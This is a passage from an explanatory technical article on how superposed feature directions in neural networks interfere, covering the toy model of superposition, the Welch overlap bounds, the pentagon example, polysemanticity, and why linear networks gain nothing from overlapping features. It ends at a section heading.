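# Interference between superposed features and how nonlinearities suppress it

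## Features, directions and the toy model

In a neural network, interference is the unwanted contribution that one stored piece of information makes when a later part of the network reads a different one. Networks store information as lists of numbers, and a list can hold more items than it has entries if the items share entries. Reading one item then gives a slightly wrong result whenever certain others are present. Interference is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internal numbers what it computes. Much of the current theory goes back to a deliberately tiny network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained on artificial data for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

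### Activations and features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The numbers it outputs for a particular input, such as an image or a passage of text, are its activations. If a layer outputs $m$ numbers, its width is $m$, and its activations form a vector, which is a point in $m$-dimensional space. In transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the width is typically between 768 and 8,192 (Guha, 2026, *Representational Capacity*).

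A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value that is zero when the property is absent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "contains a dog". It is less clear what should count as a feature in general. Elhage and colleagues considered admitting any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". They also considered admitting only properties that people understand, which would rule out a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network had found but chemists had not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (a unit that produces one number in a layer's output), and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. The toy model avoids this difficulty because the experimenters define the features themselves.

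The working assumption about how a layer stores features is that each one has a direction. Write $x_i$ for the value of feature $i$, and $w_i$ for a fixed vector, its feature direction. With $d$ features in all, the activations are

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_d w_d .$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by that feature's value on the input. Only active features, those with a nonzero value on the input, contribute to the sum. The features may be complicated functions of the input, since the hypothesis concerns only the step from feature values to activations.

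The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from arithmetic on the vectors that language models assign to words. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though when Guha repeated the sum, "queen" was among the 40 closest vectors but not first. There is also a practical reason to expect directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, meaning it multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. If a feature has its own direction, the next layer can use it in one such step.

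### Reading a feature

The step is an inner product. To take the inner product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. In geometrical terms

$$v \cdot h = \|v\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The result is positive when they point roughly the same way, negative when they point roughly opposite ways, and zero when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. If $w_i$ has length 1 and is orthogonal to every other feature direction, then $w_i \cdot h$ equals $x_i$ exactly, whatever else is active.

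Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features, with directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$. If their values are 0.7 and 0.2, the activations are $(0.7, 0.2)$, and the inner product with $w_1$ returns the first feature's value, 0.7. If the layer also represents a third feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value 0.5, the activations become $(1.0, 0.6)$, and the inner product with $w_1$ returns 1.0 instead of 0.7.

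A neuron in the next layer takes an inner product, adds a constant called the bias, and then applies a nonlinear function. The most important such function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot h + b)$. A negative bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of $-0.3$, the neuron outputs zero until the inner product passes 0.3. In the example, that bias would happen to correct the reading of 1.0 to 0.7, but it would also turn a correct 0.7 into 0.4 whenever the third feature was absent.

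Guha describes the weight vectors inside a transformer as collections of probes, which produce scores by taking inner products. The nonlinear function acts only on these scores, so the angles between feature directions affect the scores before the nonlinearity can reduce interference.

### More features than dimensions

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer that kept all its features orthogonal could store only a few thousand of them. A language model's vocabulary alone has between 30,000 and 130,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), by Guha's figures. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the same mismatch and add that a model must also represent abstract concepts. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of feature directions from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including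 one for the Golden Gate Bridge. That figure is an estimate, and this type of extraction method can split one feature into several, but the splitting would have to be extreme for the true number to be only in the thousands.

Most of these features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, so the probability $p$ that it is active is small. For example, few positions in an image contain a dog's head, and few tokens in a text refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

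Two mathematical results suggest that a network might represent more features than it has dimensions. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension, a result related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In compressed sensing, a vector with few nonzero entries can often be recovered from far fewer measurements than it has entries. But compressed-sensing algorithms can run for as many steps as necessary, while a network layer applies only one linear map and one nonlinearity. These results therefore leave open whether an ordinary network could do anything similar, and whether it would learn to do so in training.

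Superposition means storing features along overlapping directions from which each feature can still be read. Prieto and colleagues define it by two conditions on a set of features. First, each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other direction in the set. Second, a single decoder, a rule for computing feature values from $h$, must recover every feature with a mean squared error no larger than a small fraction of that feature's variance. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify.

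Superposition requires feature directions to overlap, which distinguishes it from polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features lie along the two axes of a plane and both are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and each feature can still be read out perfectly. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a common sign of superposition but not proof of it.

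### The toy model

To find out whether training produces superposition at all, Elhage and colleagues needed a network whose features they knew for certain, so they made the features up. Each input is a vector $x$ of $d$ feature values. Every value is, independently of the rest, zero with probability $1 - p$, and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. (The paper's own letters are $n$ for the number of features and $S$ for the probability that a feature is zero, so $p$ is its $1 - S$.) The network has to push these $d$ values through a layer of only $m$ numbers and then restore them:

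$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has $d$ columns, and column $i$ is the feature direction $w_i$, so $Wx$ is the sum of feature directions given earlier. Multiplying by the transpose $W^{T}$ takes the inner product of $h$ with each $w_i$, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store it. This tied readout makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The vector $b$ holds one bias per feature. A bias allows the network to output the average value of a feature it does not store, and the experiments showed that a negative bias allows it to discard small amounts of noise. A linear model used for comparison is identical except that it has no ReLU.

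Some features also matter more than others. A floppy-ear detector, for example, is more useful than most features to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. The toy model includes this in its loss, the number that training reduces, by multiplying the squared error on each feature $i$ by a fixed importance $I_i$ and adding up the results. A network that cannot reconstruct every feature will then minimize its loss by dropping the least important ones.

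These are strong simplifications. Real features are seldom independent of one another and are not all equally rare. Elhage and colleagues themselves call the even spread of values arbitrary.

### The first experiment

The first experiment has 20 features and 5 dimensions. Importance falls off as $I_i = 0.7^i$, so each feature counts for 70 percent of the one before it. The last is worth about a thousandth of the first, and the top five together carry about 83 percent of the total. Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU model at seven levels of sparsity, with $p$ equal to 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. The range is wide. At $p = 1$ all twenty features are active on every input, and at $p = 0.1$ two are active on average. At $p = 0.001$ some 98 percent of inputs are entirely blank, and two or more features turn up together about once in 5,000 inputs. (An interactive web version,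 *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets a reader train the network at each level.)

*Toy Models of Superposition* measures two quantities in the trained networks. The first is the length of $w_i$, which is near 1 if the network stores feature $i$ and near 0 if not. The second measures how much the feature shares its dimension with others, and is found by projecting all the other feature directions onto $w_i$ and summing the squares. A sum of zero means the feature has a dimension to itself. A sum of 1 or more means some group of other features can drive its readout as strongly as the feature itself does.

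The linear model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. Sparsity did not change this solution. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compressing data, would give essentially the same result.

On dense data, with every feature always active, the ReLU model did the same. Its biases were zero for the features it stored and equal to the average value for those it did not. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five of them in directions that were no longer all orthogonal. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important ones kept their own for a while. At first, features shared a dimension in antipodal pairs, with the two features pointing in exactly opposite directions. At high sparsity, other arrangements replaced the pairs, every feature was in superposition, and negative biases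 appeared.

A smaller version with five features in two dimensions is easier to picture. On dense data, the two most important features sit at right angles and the network ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, four of them form two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent all five point to the corners of a pentagon. A larger version, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, looked like the original on a bigger scale. In comments published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Spencer Becker-Kahn, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, and Marius Hobbhahn, reported independently reproducing some or all of these basic results.

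In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) rebuilt the toy model from scratch under different conditions, with 20 dimensions and equal importance for all features, and trained each configuration three times. With 40 features, none shared a dimension on dense data. When each feature was absent 30 percent of the time, about 74 percent of features shared one, and at 60 percent absence hardly any had a dimension to itself.

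Bal also tested 20 features in 20 dimensions, where no features need to share a dimension. When each feature was absent 99 percent of the time, about 82 percent of the features still appeared to share. This happened because rare features appear in few training examples, so the network learns them slowly. The sharing vanished when Bal raised the number of training steps from 1,500 to 8,000. Some apparent superposition at high sparsity may therefore be due only to insufficient training.

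Size does not seem to explain this either. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. The model stored more features than it had dimensions at every width they tried, although at small widths it left many out altogether.

This result, however, comes from a 2022 toy model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself would carry over more readily than the tidy geometry. The toy model only copies its input, whereas a language model uses many layers to predict the next token of a text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their own version of the toy model, but they found strong superposition in four families of open language models, which is some reason to take the toy model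 seriously. Later sections examine how far its results apply to real networks.

In the toy model, at least, the comparison is well controlled, because the linear and ReLU models differ only in the output function and the seven ReLU networks differ only in how rare their features are. All of them could have used overlapping directions, but training produced overlap only in ReLU networks with sparse features. What harm does sharing a dimension do, and how do the ReLU and the rarity of features make it tolerable?

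## What interference is and how much of it is unavoidable

The harm appears when the network reads a feature. For a tied readout, writing $h$ out as a sum of feature directions gives

$$w_i \cdot h = \underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 x_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j}_{\text{interference}} .$$

Prieto and colleagues split the readout this way, as do Shi and colleagues, who call the second term cross-talk. The signal is feature $i$'s value times the squared length of its direction $w_i$, so a direction of length 1 returns the value unchanged. Every other feature $j$ adds its value times its overlap with feature $i$, the inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$.

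In the earlier example, the first feature had direction $(1, 0)$ and value 0.7, and the third had direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value 0.5. Their overlap is 0.6, so the third feature added interference of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the first feature's readout, making it 1.0 instead of 0.7. The second feature added nothing because its direction is orthogonal to the first feature's.

Overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix $W^T W$, the $d \times d$ table of inner products between feature directions. They depend only on the weights, so once training ends they are the same for every input. Interference also depends on the input, because only active features contribute to the sum. If the third feature is absent, the overlap is still 0.6 but the interference from it is zero. A feature can receive interference even when it is inactive. If only the third feature is present, the readout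 of the first is 0.3 when it should be zero.

The literature does not always distinguish the interference that a model's weights can produce from the interference that occurs, which depends on the inputs. Elhage and colleagues, for example, also use "interference" for the sum of squared overlaps in a linear model. That sum measures how much interference the weights can produce.

### The smallest possible overlap

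With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. L. R. Welch derived a lower bound on this overlap in a 1974 paper on signals for communication channels. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a short geometric proof.

Suppose every feature direction has length 1. The Gram matrix then has $d$ ones on its diagonal, so its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is $d$. The trace also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular axes. None of these eigenvalues is negative, and at most $m$ of them differ from zero, because $W$ has only $m$ rows. So at most $m$ positive numbers have to add up to $d$. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $m$ equal $d/m$, and it is then $m (d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum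 of all the squared entries, so those entries add up to at least $d^2/m$. The diagonal accounts for $d$ of this, which leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d \;=\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m} .$$

With $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, a feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least $d/m - 1$ on average. This bound is 1 when there are twice as many features as dimensions, and 9 when there are ten times as many. A network can get below the bound by shortening its feature directions, but this also weakens the signal.

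Directions that meet the bound exactly form a tight frame, meaning they cover all dimensions of the space evenly. For example, with one antipodal pair per dimension, each feature has an overlap of $-1$ with its partner and 0 with all the others, so its squared overlaps add up to 1. The bound limits only the total, which can fall on a single pair or spread over thousands of features.

A related limit applies to the largest single overlap. There are $d(d-1)$ squared overlaps in the sum, and the largest of them must be at least as large as their average, so

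$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that only an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size, reaches this limit. One example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where every overlap is $-1/2$. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the limit approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 0.016 for a layer of width 4,096. According to Liu and colleagues, such frames can contain only about $m^2/2$ directions, or some 8 million at that width. With more features than that, some overlaps must exceed the limit.

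Directions chosen at random have a mean squared overlap of about $1/m$, as Guo and colleagues note in their analysis of the toy model. The smallest possible mean is roughly half that when $d = 2m$, but only about 10 percent lower than the random value when $d = 10m$ and 1 percent lower when $d = 100m$. So in a layer with very many features, training can barely reduce the average squared overlap below its random value, though it can still affect which features overlap and with what sign.

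### The pentagon

The five-feature, two-dimensional network from the first experiments is small enough to check by hand. Its five feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each feature has two neighbors, with overlap $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and two features on the far side, with overlap $\cos 144° = -0.809$. The squared overlaps add up to $2 \times 0.095 + 2 \times 0.655 = 1.5$ per feature and 7.5 in total. This equals the lower bound, $5 \times 3 / 2 = 7.5$.

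This arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.809, above the lower limit of 0.612 for five features in two dimensions. No other arrangement in the plane does better, because among any five lines through a point, two must lie within 36 degrees of each other, and $\cos 36° = 0.809$.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) expresses the same constraint as a limit on total capacity. For unit directions, a feature's capacity is the reciprocal of 1 plus the sum of its squared overlaps with the other features, and the capacities of all features add up to at most $m$. Each feature of the pentagon has a capacity of $1/2.5 = 0.4$, so the five add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

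The overlaps are the same on every input, but the readouts vary widely. The table gives the tied readouts, before any bias or ReLU, when each active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.500 | −1.618 | −0.500 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
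| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, its own readout is correct and the other four are wrong. With features 1 and 3 active, feature 2 is absent and yet has the highest readout, because the other two directions add up to a vector that points along its own. With all five equally active, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero, exactly as on an empty input. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, a point that Shi and colleagues make about three features at 120 degrees. (Trained pentagons deviate slightly from unit length, since the network also learns negative biases, which a later section covers.)

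### Changing the readout

The bounds above apply to feature directions. They limit interference directly only if the readout is tied. A network can also read feature $i$ along some other vector $v_i$, and the readout is then

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j .$$

The interference now depends on $V^T W$, where $V$ is the matrix with columns $v_i$, but the stored directions and their overlaps in $W^T W$ do not change.

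In the three-feature example, we could read the first feature along $v_1 = (1, -0.75)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. This vector is orthogonal to the third feature's direction, so the third feature would no longer interfere. But its inner product with the second feature's direction $(0, 1)$ is $-0.75$, so the second feature, which did not interfere before, would now lower the readout from 0.7 to 0.55. The change would help overall if the second feature were much rarer than the third.

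A readout can also reduce interference by weakening the signal. Suppose the pentagon's five features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The tied readout then has an expected squared error of 7.5 over the five features, all of it from interference. Multiplying every readout by 0.4 reduces the error from interference to 1.2, but the weakened signal adds an error of 1.8, for a total of 3. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can do better here, and that for any tight frame of unit directions the best untied readout divides the tied readout's error by $d/m$.

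Restricting the toy model to a tied readout may have little effect on the solution it learns. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of a toy model with separate encoder and decoder matrices, in which the product of the two still had equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that averaged zero.

### Noise and correlation

Interference often looks like random noise, and treating it that way is convenient for theorists. Guo and colleagues approximate it by a normal distribution centered on zero, whose variance is the product of the number of active features, the mean square of their values, and the mean squared overlap. With 50 active features of value 1 in a layer of width 4,096, this gives a typical interference of about 0.11. The approximation predicted the loss of their trained networks well.

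Unlike random noise, interference is the same each time the network sees the same input, so somebody who knows the overlaps can exploit them. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of $+1/64$ with some target feature, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Because the contributions all have the same sign, they add up to about 0.16, whereas 100 contributions with random signs would typically add up to about 0.016. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the guarantees of compressed sensing hold with high probability for random inputs but do not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small chosen perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed. This supports the mechanism in a network with known features, but does not show how much of the vulnerability of large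 networks comes from interference.

Correlation differs from interference because it is a property of the data. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same texts, their readouts will tend to be high together even when their directions are orthogonal and there is no interference. Two unrelated features can also have directions that overlap heavily. During training, however, a network can arrange correlated features so that the interference between them is useful, as a later section describes.

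### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

The two conditions by which Prieto and colleagues define superposition reflect the distinction between weights and inputs. The first, overlap, depends only on the weights, although they label it "Interference". The second, recoverability, requires a single decoder $\psi$ that achieves

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

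for every feature in the set, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

The second condition depends on the data, so the same weights can satisfy the definition for one kind of input and fail it for another. Shi and colleagues give the example of an antipodal pair of features that are either 0 or 1. A ReLU decoder recovers both features correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel. Its score is $1 - p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that each feature is active. The score is about 0.99 when $p$ is 1 percent and 0.33 when $p$ is 40 percent.

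Neither condition involves neurons, and polysemantic neurons can occur without interference, as in the earlier pair of orthogonal directions rotated by 45 degrees. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives another case, in which the computation itself mixes features. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by approximating the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$ and taking the difference. Its neurons respond to both inputs, even though the problem has only two features and two dimensions.

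Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemantic neurons even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and called this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a tied ReLU network without biases, with $d$ features and $m$ neurons. Each training input contains one feature, and a penalty on the activations pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight is largest. Two features start out on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, interference pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the negative readout and both features stay. This predicts about $d^2/4m$ shared neurons, which is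 64 for 256 features on 256 neurons and 4 for the same number of features on 4,096 neurons. Experiments over that range of widths agreed with the prediction.

Unlike the rotated pair, these features overlap. Each shared neuron holds an antipodal pair with an overlap of $-1$, and both features are recoverable on inputs with one feature at a time, so the pair meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions. But the lower bound on overlap is zero here, so all of the overlap is avoidable. Longer training removed such sharing in Bal's networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions. Here, the pair causes no error on any training input, so reducing the error does not separate the features. Inputs that contained both features would produce an error. When a reader raised this, the researchers agreed that the result is sensitive to it, but argued that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur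 together in practice.

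## Why a linear network gains nothing from superposition

In the first toy experiment, the linear model kept only as many features as it had dimensions, no matter how rare the features were. Elhage and colleagues rely on earlier work for the proof that it could not do better. The premises of this short proof show where a nonlinearity such as a ReLU could change the result.

### The proof

A linear model outputs $x' = Mx + b$, where $M = W^T W$ for a tied readout and $M = V^T W$ for an untied one. Either way, the model compresses the $d$ feature values into $m$ numbers, so $M$ has rank at most $m$, meaning its outputs span at most $m$ dimensions.

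Start with the bias. For a given $M$, the squared error is smallest when the average error on every output is zero. This requires $b = (I - M)\mu$, where $\mu$ holds the average value of each feature and $I$, without a subscript, is the identity matrix. The error is then

$$x - x' = (I - M)(x - \mu).$$

With the best bias, the model therefore behaves like a bias-free model whose inputs have been centered to mean zero. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar derivation.

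Now suppose that the features are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The products of different features' deviations average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|^2 = \sigma^2 \|I - M\|_F^2 = \sigma^2 \Big[ \sum_i (1 - M_{ii})^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}^2 \Big].$$

The expression $\|I - M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $I - M$, which is the squared distance between the two matrices. The first sum in the brackets is the error from returning features at the wrong strength, and the second is the error from interference.

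The last step uses the rank. Since $M$ has rank at most $m$, there are at least $d - m$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors $u$ with $Mu = 0$. These are combinations of feature values that have no effect on the output. For each of them $(I - M)u = u$, which has length 1. The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of the squared lengths it gives to any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors, so

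$$\|I - M\|_F^2 \geq d - m.$$

Storing $m$ features at right angles and dropping the others reaches this limit exactly, so overlapping directions cannot do better. With the stored features at right angles, $M$ has $m$ ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and each dropped feature adds its own variance to the error.

With five features in two dimensions, the minimum loss for a linear network is 3, in units of the variance. The pentagon of unit directions with a tied readout has a loss of 7.5, as the previous section showed. That is worse than storing nothing, since a network that always output the five averages would have a loss of 5. Any tight frame of unit directions with more than twice as many features as dimensions is also worse than storing nothing.

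When features differ in importance, weighting the error on feature $i$ by $I_i$ multiplies row $i$ of $I - M$ by $\sqrt{I_i}$. The task is then to approximate a diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{I_i}$ by a matrix of rank $m$. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the best approximation keeps the $m$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The network should therefore store the $m$ most important features, and its loss is $\sigma^2$ times the total importance of the others. If the variances also differ, the network should store the $m$ features with the largest importance times variance.

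### Overlap is possible but does not pay

The proof allows overlap in the best solution. $M$ reaches the limit $d - m$ whenever it is an orthogonal projection, a matrix that leaves some $m$-dimensional subspace unchanged and removes everything perpendicular to it. Keeping $m$ features is one such projection, but there are others.

Take three features of equal importance in two dimensions. Instead of dropping one, the network can project the three feature axes onto the plane perpendicular to $(1, 1, 1)$, a construction that Elhage and colleagues use to obtain a triangle. The matrix is then

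$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/3 & -1/3 \\ -1/3 & 2/3 & -1/3 \\ -1/3 & -1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three directions are 120 degrees apart and have squared length $2/3$, so every overlap is $-1/3$. The weakened signals contribute $3 \times 1/9 = 1/3$ to the squared error and the interference contributes $6 \times 1/9 = 2/3$. The total is 1, the same as the error from dropping one feature. Both approaches also lose one dimension of information, which is the sum of the three values under superposition and the dropped feature's value otherwise.

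Scaling the pentagon's readouts by 0.4, as in the previous section, also produces a projection. Every feature then has an error of 0.6, while a network that keeps two features has an error of 0 on those two and 1 on each of the other three. The total is 3 in both cases, and a linear network can only change how it is divided among the features, not reduce it. The $R^2$ recoverability scores of $d$ uncorrelated features under a linear readout add up to at most $m$.

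A linear model never benefits from representing extra features, as Elhage and colleagues write. They also write that superposition is never optimal in a linear model, but this is too strong when features are equally important, because solutions with overlapping features can tie for the best. If the last feature kept is more important than the first one dropped, the best approximation is unique and contains no interference. This was the case in the first experiment, where no two features were equally important.

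Whether overlap helps also depends on the bias. Suppose two features are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network has one dimension and no bias. Dropping one feature gives a loss equal to its mean square, $1/3$. Storing both in the same direction with weight $1/\sqrt{2}$ makes both outputs equal to the average of the two values, and the loss is only $1/12$. Overlap reduces the loss here because each feature's value helps to predict the other's average level. A bias can supply that average directly, which reduces the loss from dropping a feature to $1/12$ too. Shi and colleagues describe a comment by Tom McGrath that reports this solution in a toy model without a bias. That model had a ReLU, but it has no effect here because all the readouts are positive.

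### Why sparsity makes no difference

Sparsity affects the linear model's loss only through the variance of the features. In the toy data, a feature's variance is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which falls from about 0.083 at $p = 1$ to about 0.00033 at $p = 0.001$. Changing $p$ multiplies the loss of every arrangement by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The unit pentagon has 2.5 times the loss of keeping two features, whether the features are common or rare.

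Superposition doesn't help a linear network even if features are rare and seldom occur together, because a linear readout makes errors when only one feature is active, as in the first row of the pentagon's table. Inputs with one active feature become less frequent as $p$ falls, but so do the inputs on which a dropped feature is missed.

Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout for the antipodal pair in the previous section recovers half of each feature's variance at every value of $p$. The ReLU readout for the same pair was nearly perfect at small $p$.

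### Principal components and how networks find them

Bourlard and Kamp published the general result, which also covers correlated features, in 1988. They analyzed autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. They found that the best solution projects the data onto the principal subspace, the $m$-dimensional subspace in which the data vary most. They also showed that a nonlinear function in the middle layer does not help if the output is linear.

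Whatever the middle layer computes, a linear readout of its $m$ numbers can produce outputs only within a flat $m$-dimensional region. Independent features of equal variance also vary along the $d - m$ directions perpendicular to that region, and the outputs miss all of this variation, so the loss is again at least $(d - m)\sigma^2$. Getting below this limit requires a nonlinearity after the readout, which is where Elhage and colleagues put the ReLU in the toy model.

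Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that a linear network with one middle layer has no suboptimal minimum where training could get stuck. Its error has a single minimum, apart from different weights that give the same overall map, and every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which some direction leads downhill. With 20 features of different importance, 5 dimensions and an untied readout, there are 15,504 ways to choose which five features to keep. Each choice gives a point of zero gradient, but only keeping the five most important features gives the minimum.

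Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture that every local minimum is a global one in linear networks of any depth. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) warns that constraints on the weights, such as requiring some connections to keep fixed values, may create local minima that are not global.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, followed the weights through training. They divided the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength $s_i$. For independent features of different importance, the modes are simply the features. If $w_i$ is the direction that stores mode $i$ and $v_i$ the direction that reads it, training reduces

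$$\sum_i (s_i - v_i \cdot w_i)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The first sum makes each mode's two directions grow and align. The second pushes the reading direction of each mode away from the storing directions of all the others until they are orthogonal. When there are more modes than dimensions, only one outcome is stable, in which the network has learned the $m$ strongest modes. (If several modes are equally strong, there are many equally good ways to define them, which is why the triangle can tie with dropping a feature.)

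Saxe and colleagues also found that the time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. With a fixed step size, their equations imply that features in the toy data with $p = 0.001$ take about 250 times as long to learn as features with $p = 1$. If training stops too early, a linear network could therefore appear to treat sparse data differently. Elhage and colleagues accordingly say that the linear solution is independent of sparsity only "if optimized well enough".

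These results determine the map $M$ but not the weights. In a network with an untied readout, multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves $M$ unchanged. The network can therefore store $m$ features along heavily overlapping directions and still read each one perfectly. Kunin and colleagues showed that a penalty on the squared weights removes much of this freedom. With the penalty, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder at every point of zero gradient, so the tied readout that Elhage and colleagues imposed arises by itself. We can then calculate the individual principal directions from the decoder, not just the subspace they span. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) describes a form of penalty that aligns the weights themselves with the principal directions, in order of variance.

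### Other ways to measure error

The proof assumes independent features, although uncorrelated features are enough. When features are correlated, the principal directions mix them and a linear network can benefit from overlap, as a later section explains. The squared-error assumption is harder to relax, because a different error measure can reverse the result even for independent features.

Suppose we judge the network by its largest error on any feature. Take the three features in two dimensions again, with values between $-1$ and 1 and at most one active at a time. Dropping a feature allows an error of up to 1 when that feature is active, while the projection perpendicular to $(1, 1, 1)$ keeps the error to at most $1/3$ on every feature. The two solutions tie on squared error, but the overlapping one is better by this measure, even without a nonlinearity.

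The advantage grows with the number of features. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem by Garg and colleagues about inputs with at most $k$ active features, each between $-1$ and 1. For such inputs, a single linear map can read all $d$ features to within error $\varepsilon$ if the width is on the order of $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$. The number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the width when $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are fixed.

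This is compatible with the lower bound of $d - m$ because squared error adds up over all features. If each of a million readouts is off by 0.1, the squared errors add up to 10,000. An input with ten active features contains at most 10 units of squared signal, so outputting zero everywhere would give a far lower loss. The appropriate measure depends on what the rest of the network does with the readouts. Small errors may be harmless if a later layer uses only a few features at a time, but they may matter if it adds up thousands of readouts.

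A loss can also ignore inactive features by counting only the error on the output of one target feature per training example. If no other feature is active, every direction of length 1 gives zero loss, so all the features could share the same direction. If other features are weakly active, spreading the directions out reduces those features' effect on the target's output.

A linear network trained in this way does assign directions to 100 features in two dimensions, even with some interference on almost every training example. But this loss removes the main penalty that squared error imposes on linear networks, which is for false readouts of inactive features. It also leaves open how anything downstream would determine which of the 100 outputs to use.

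### Taking the largest readout

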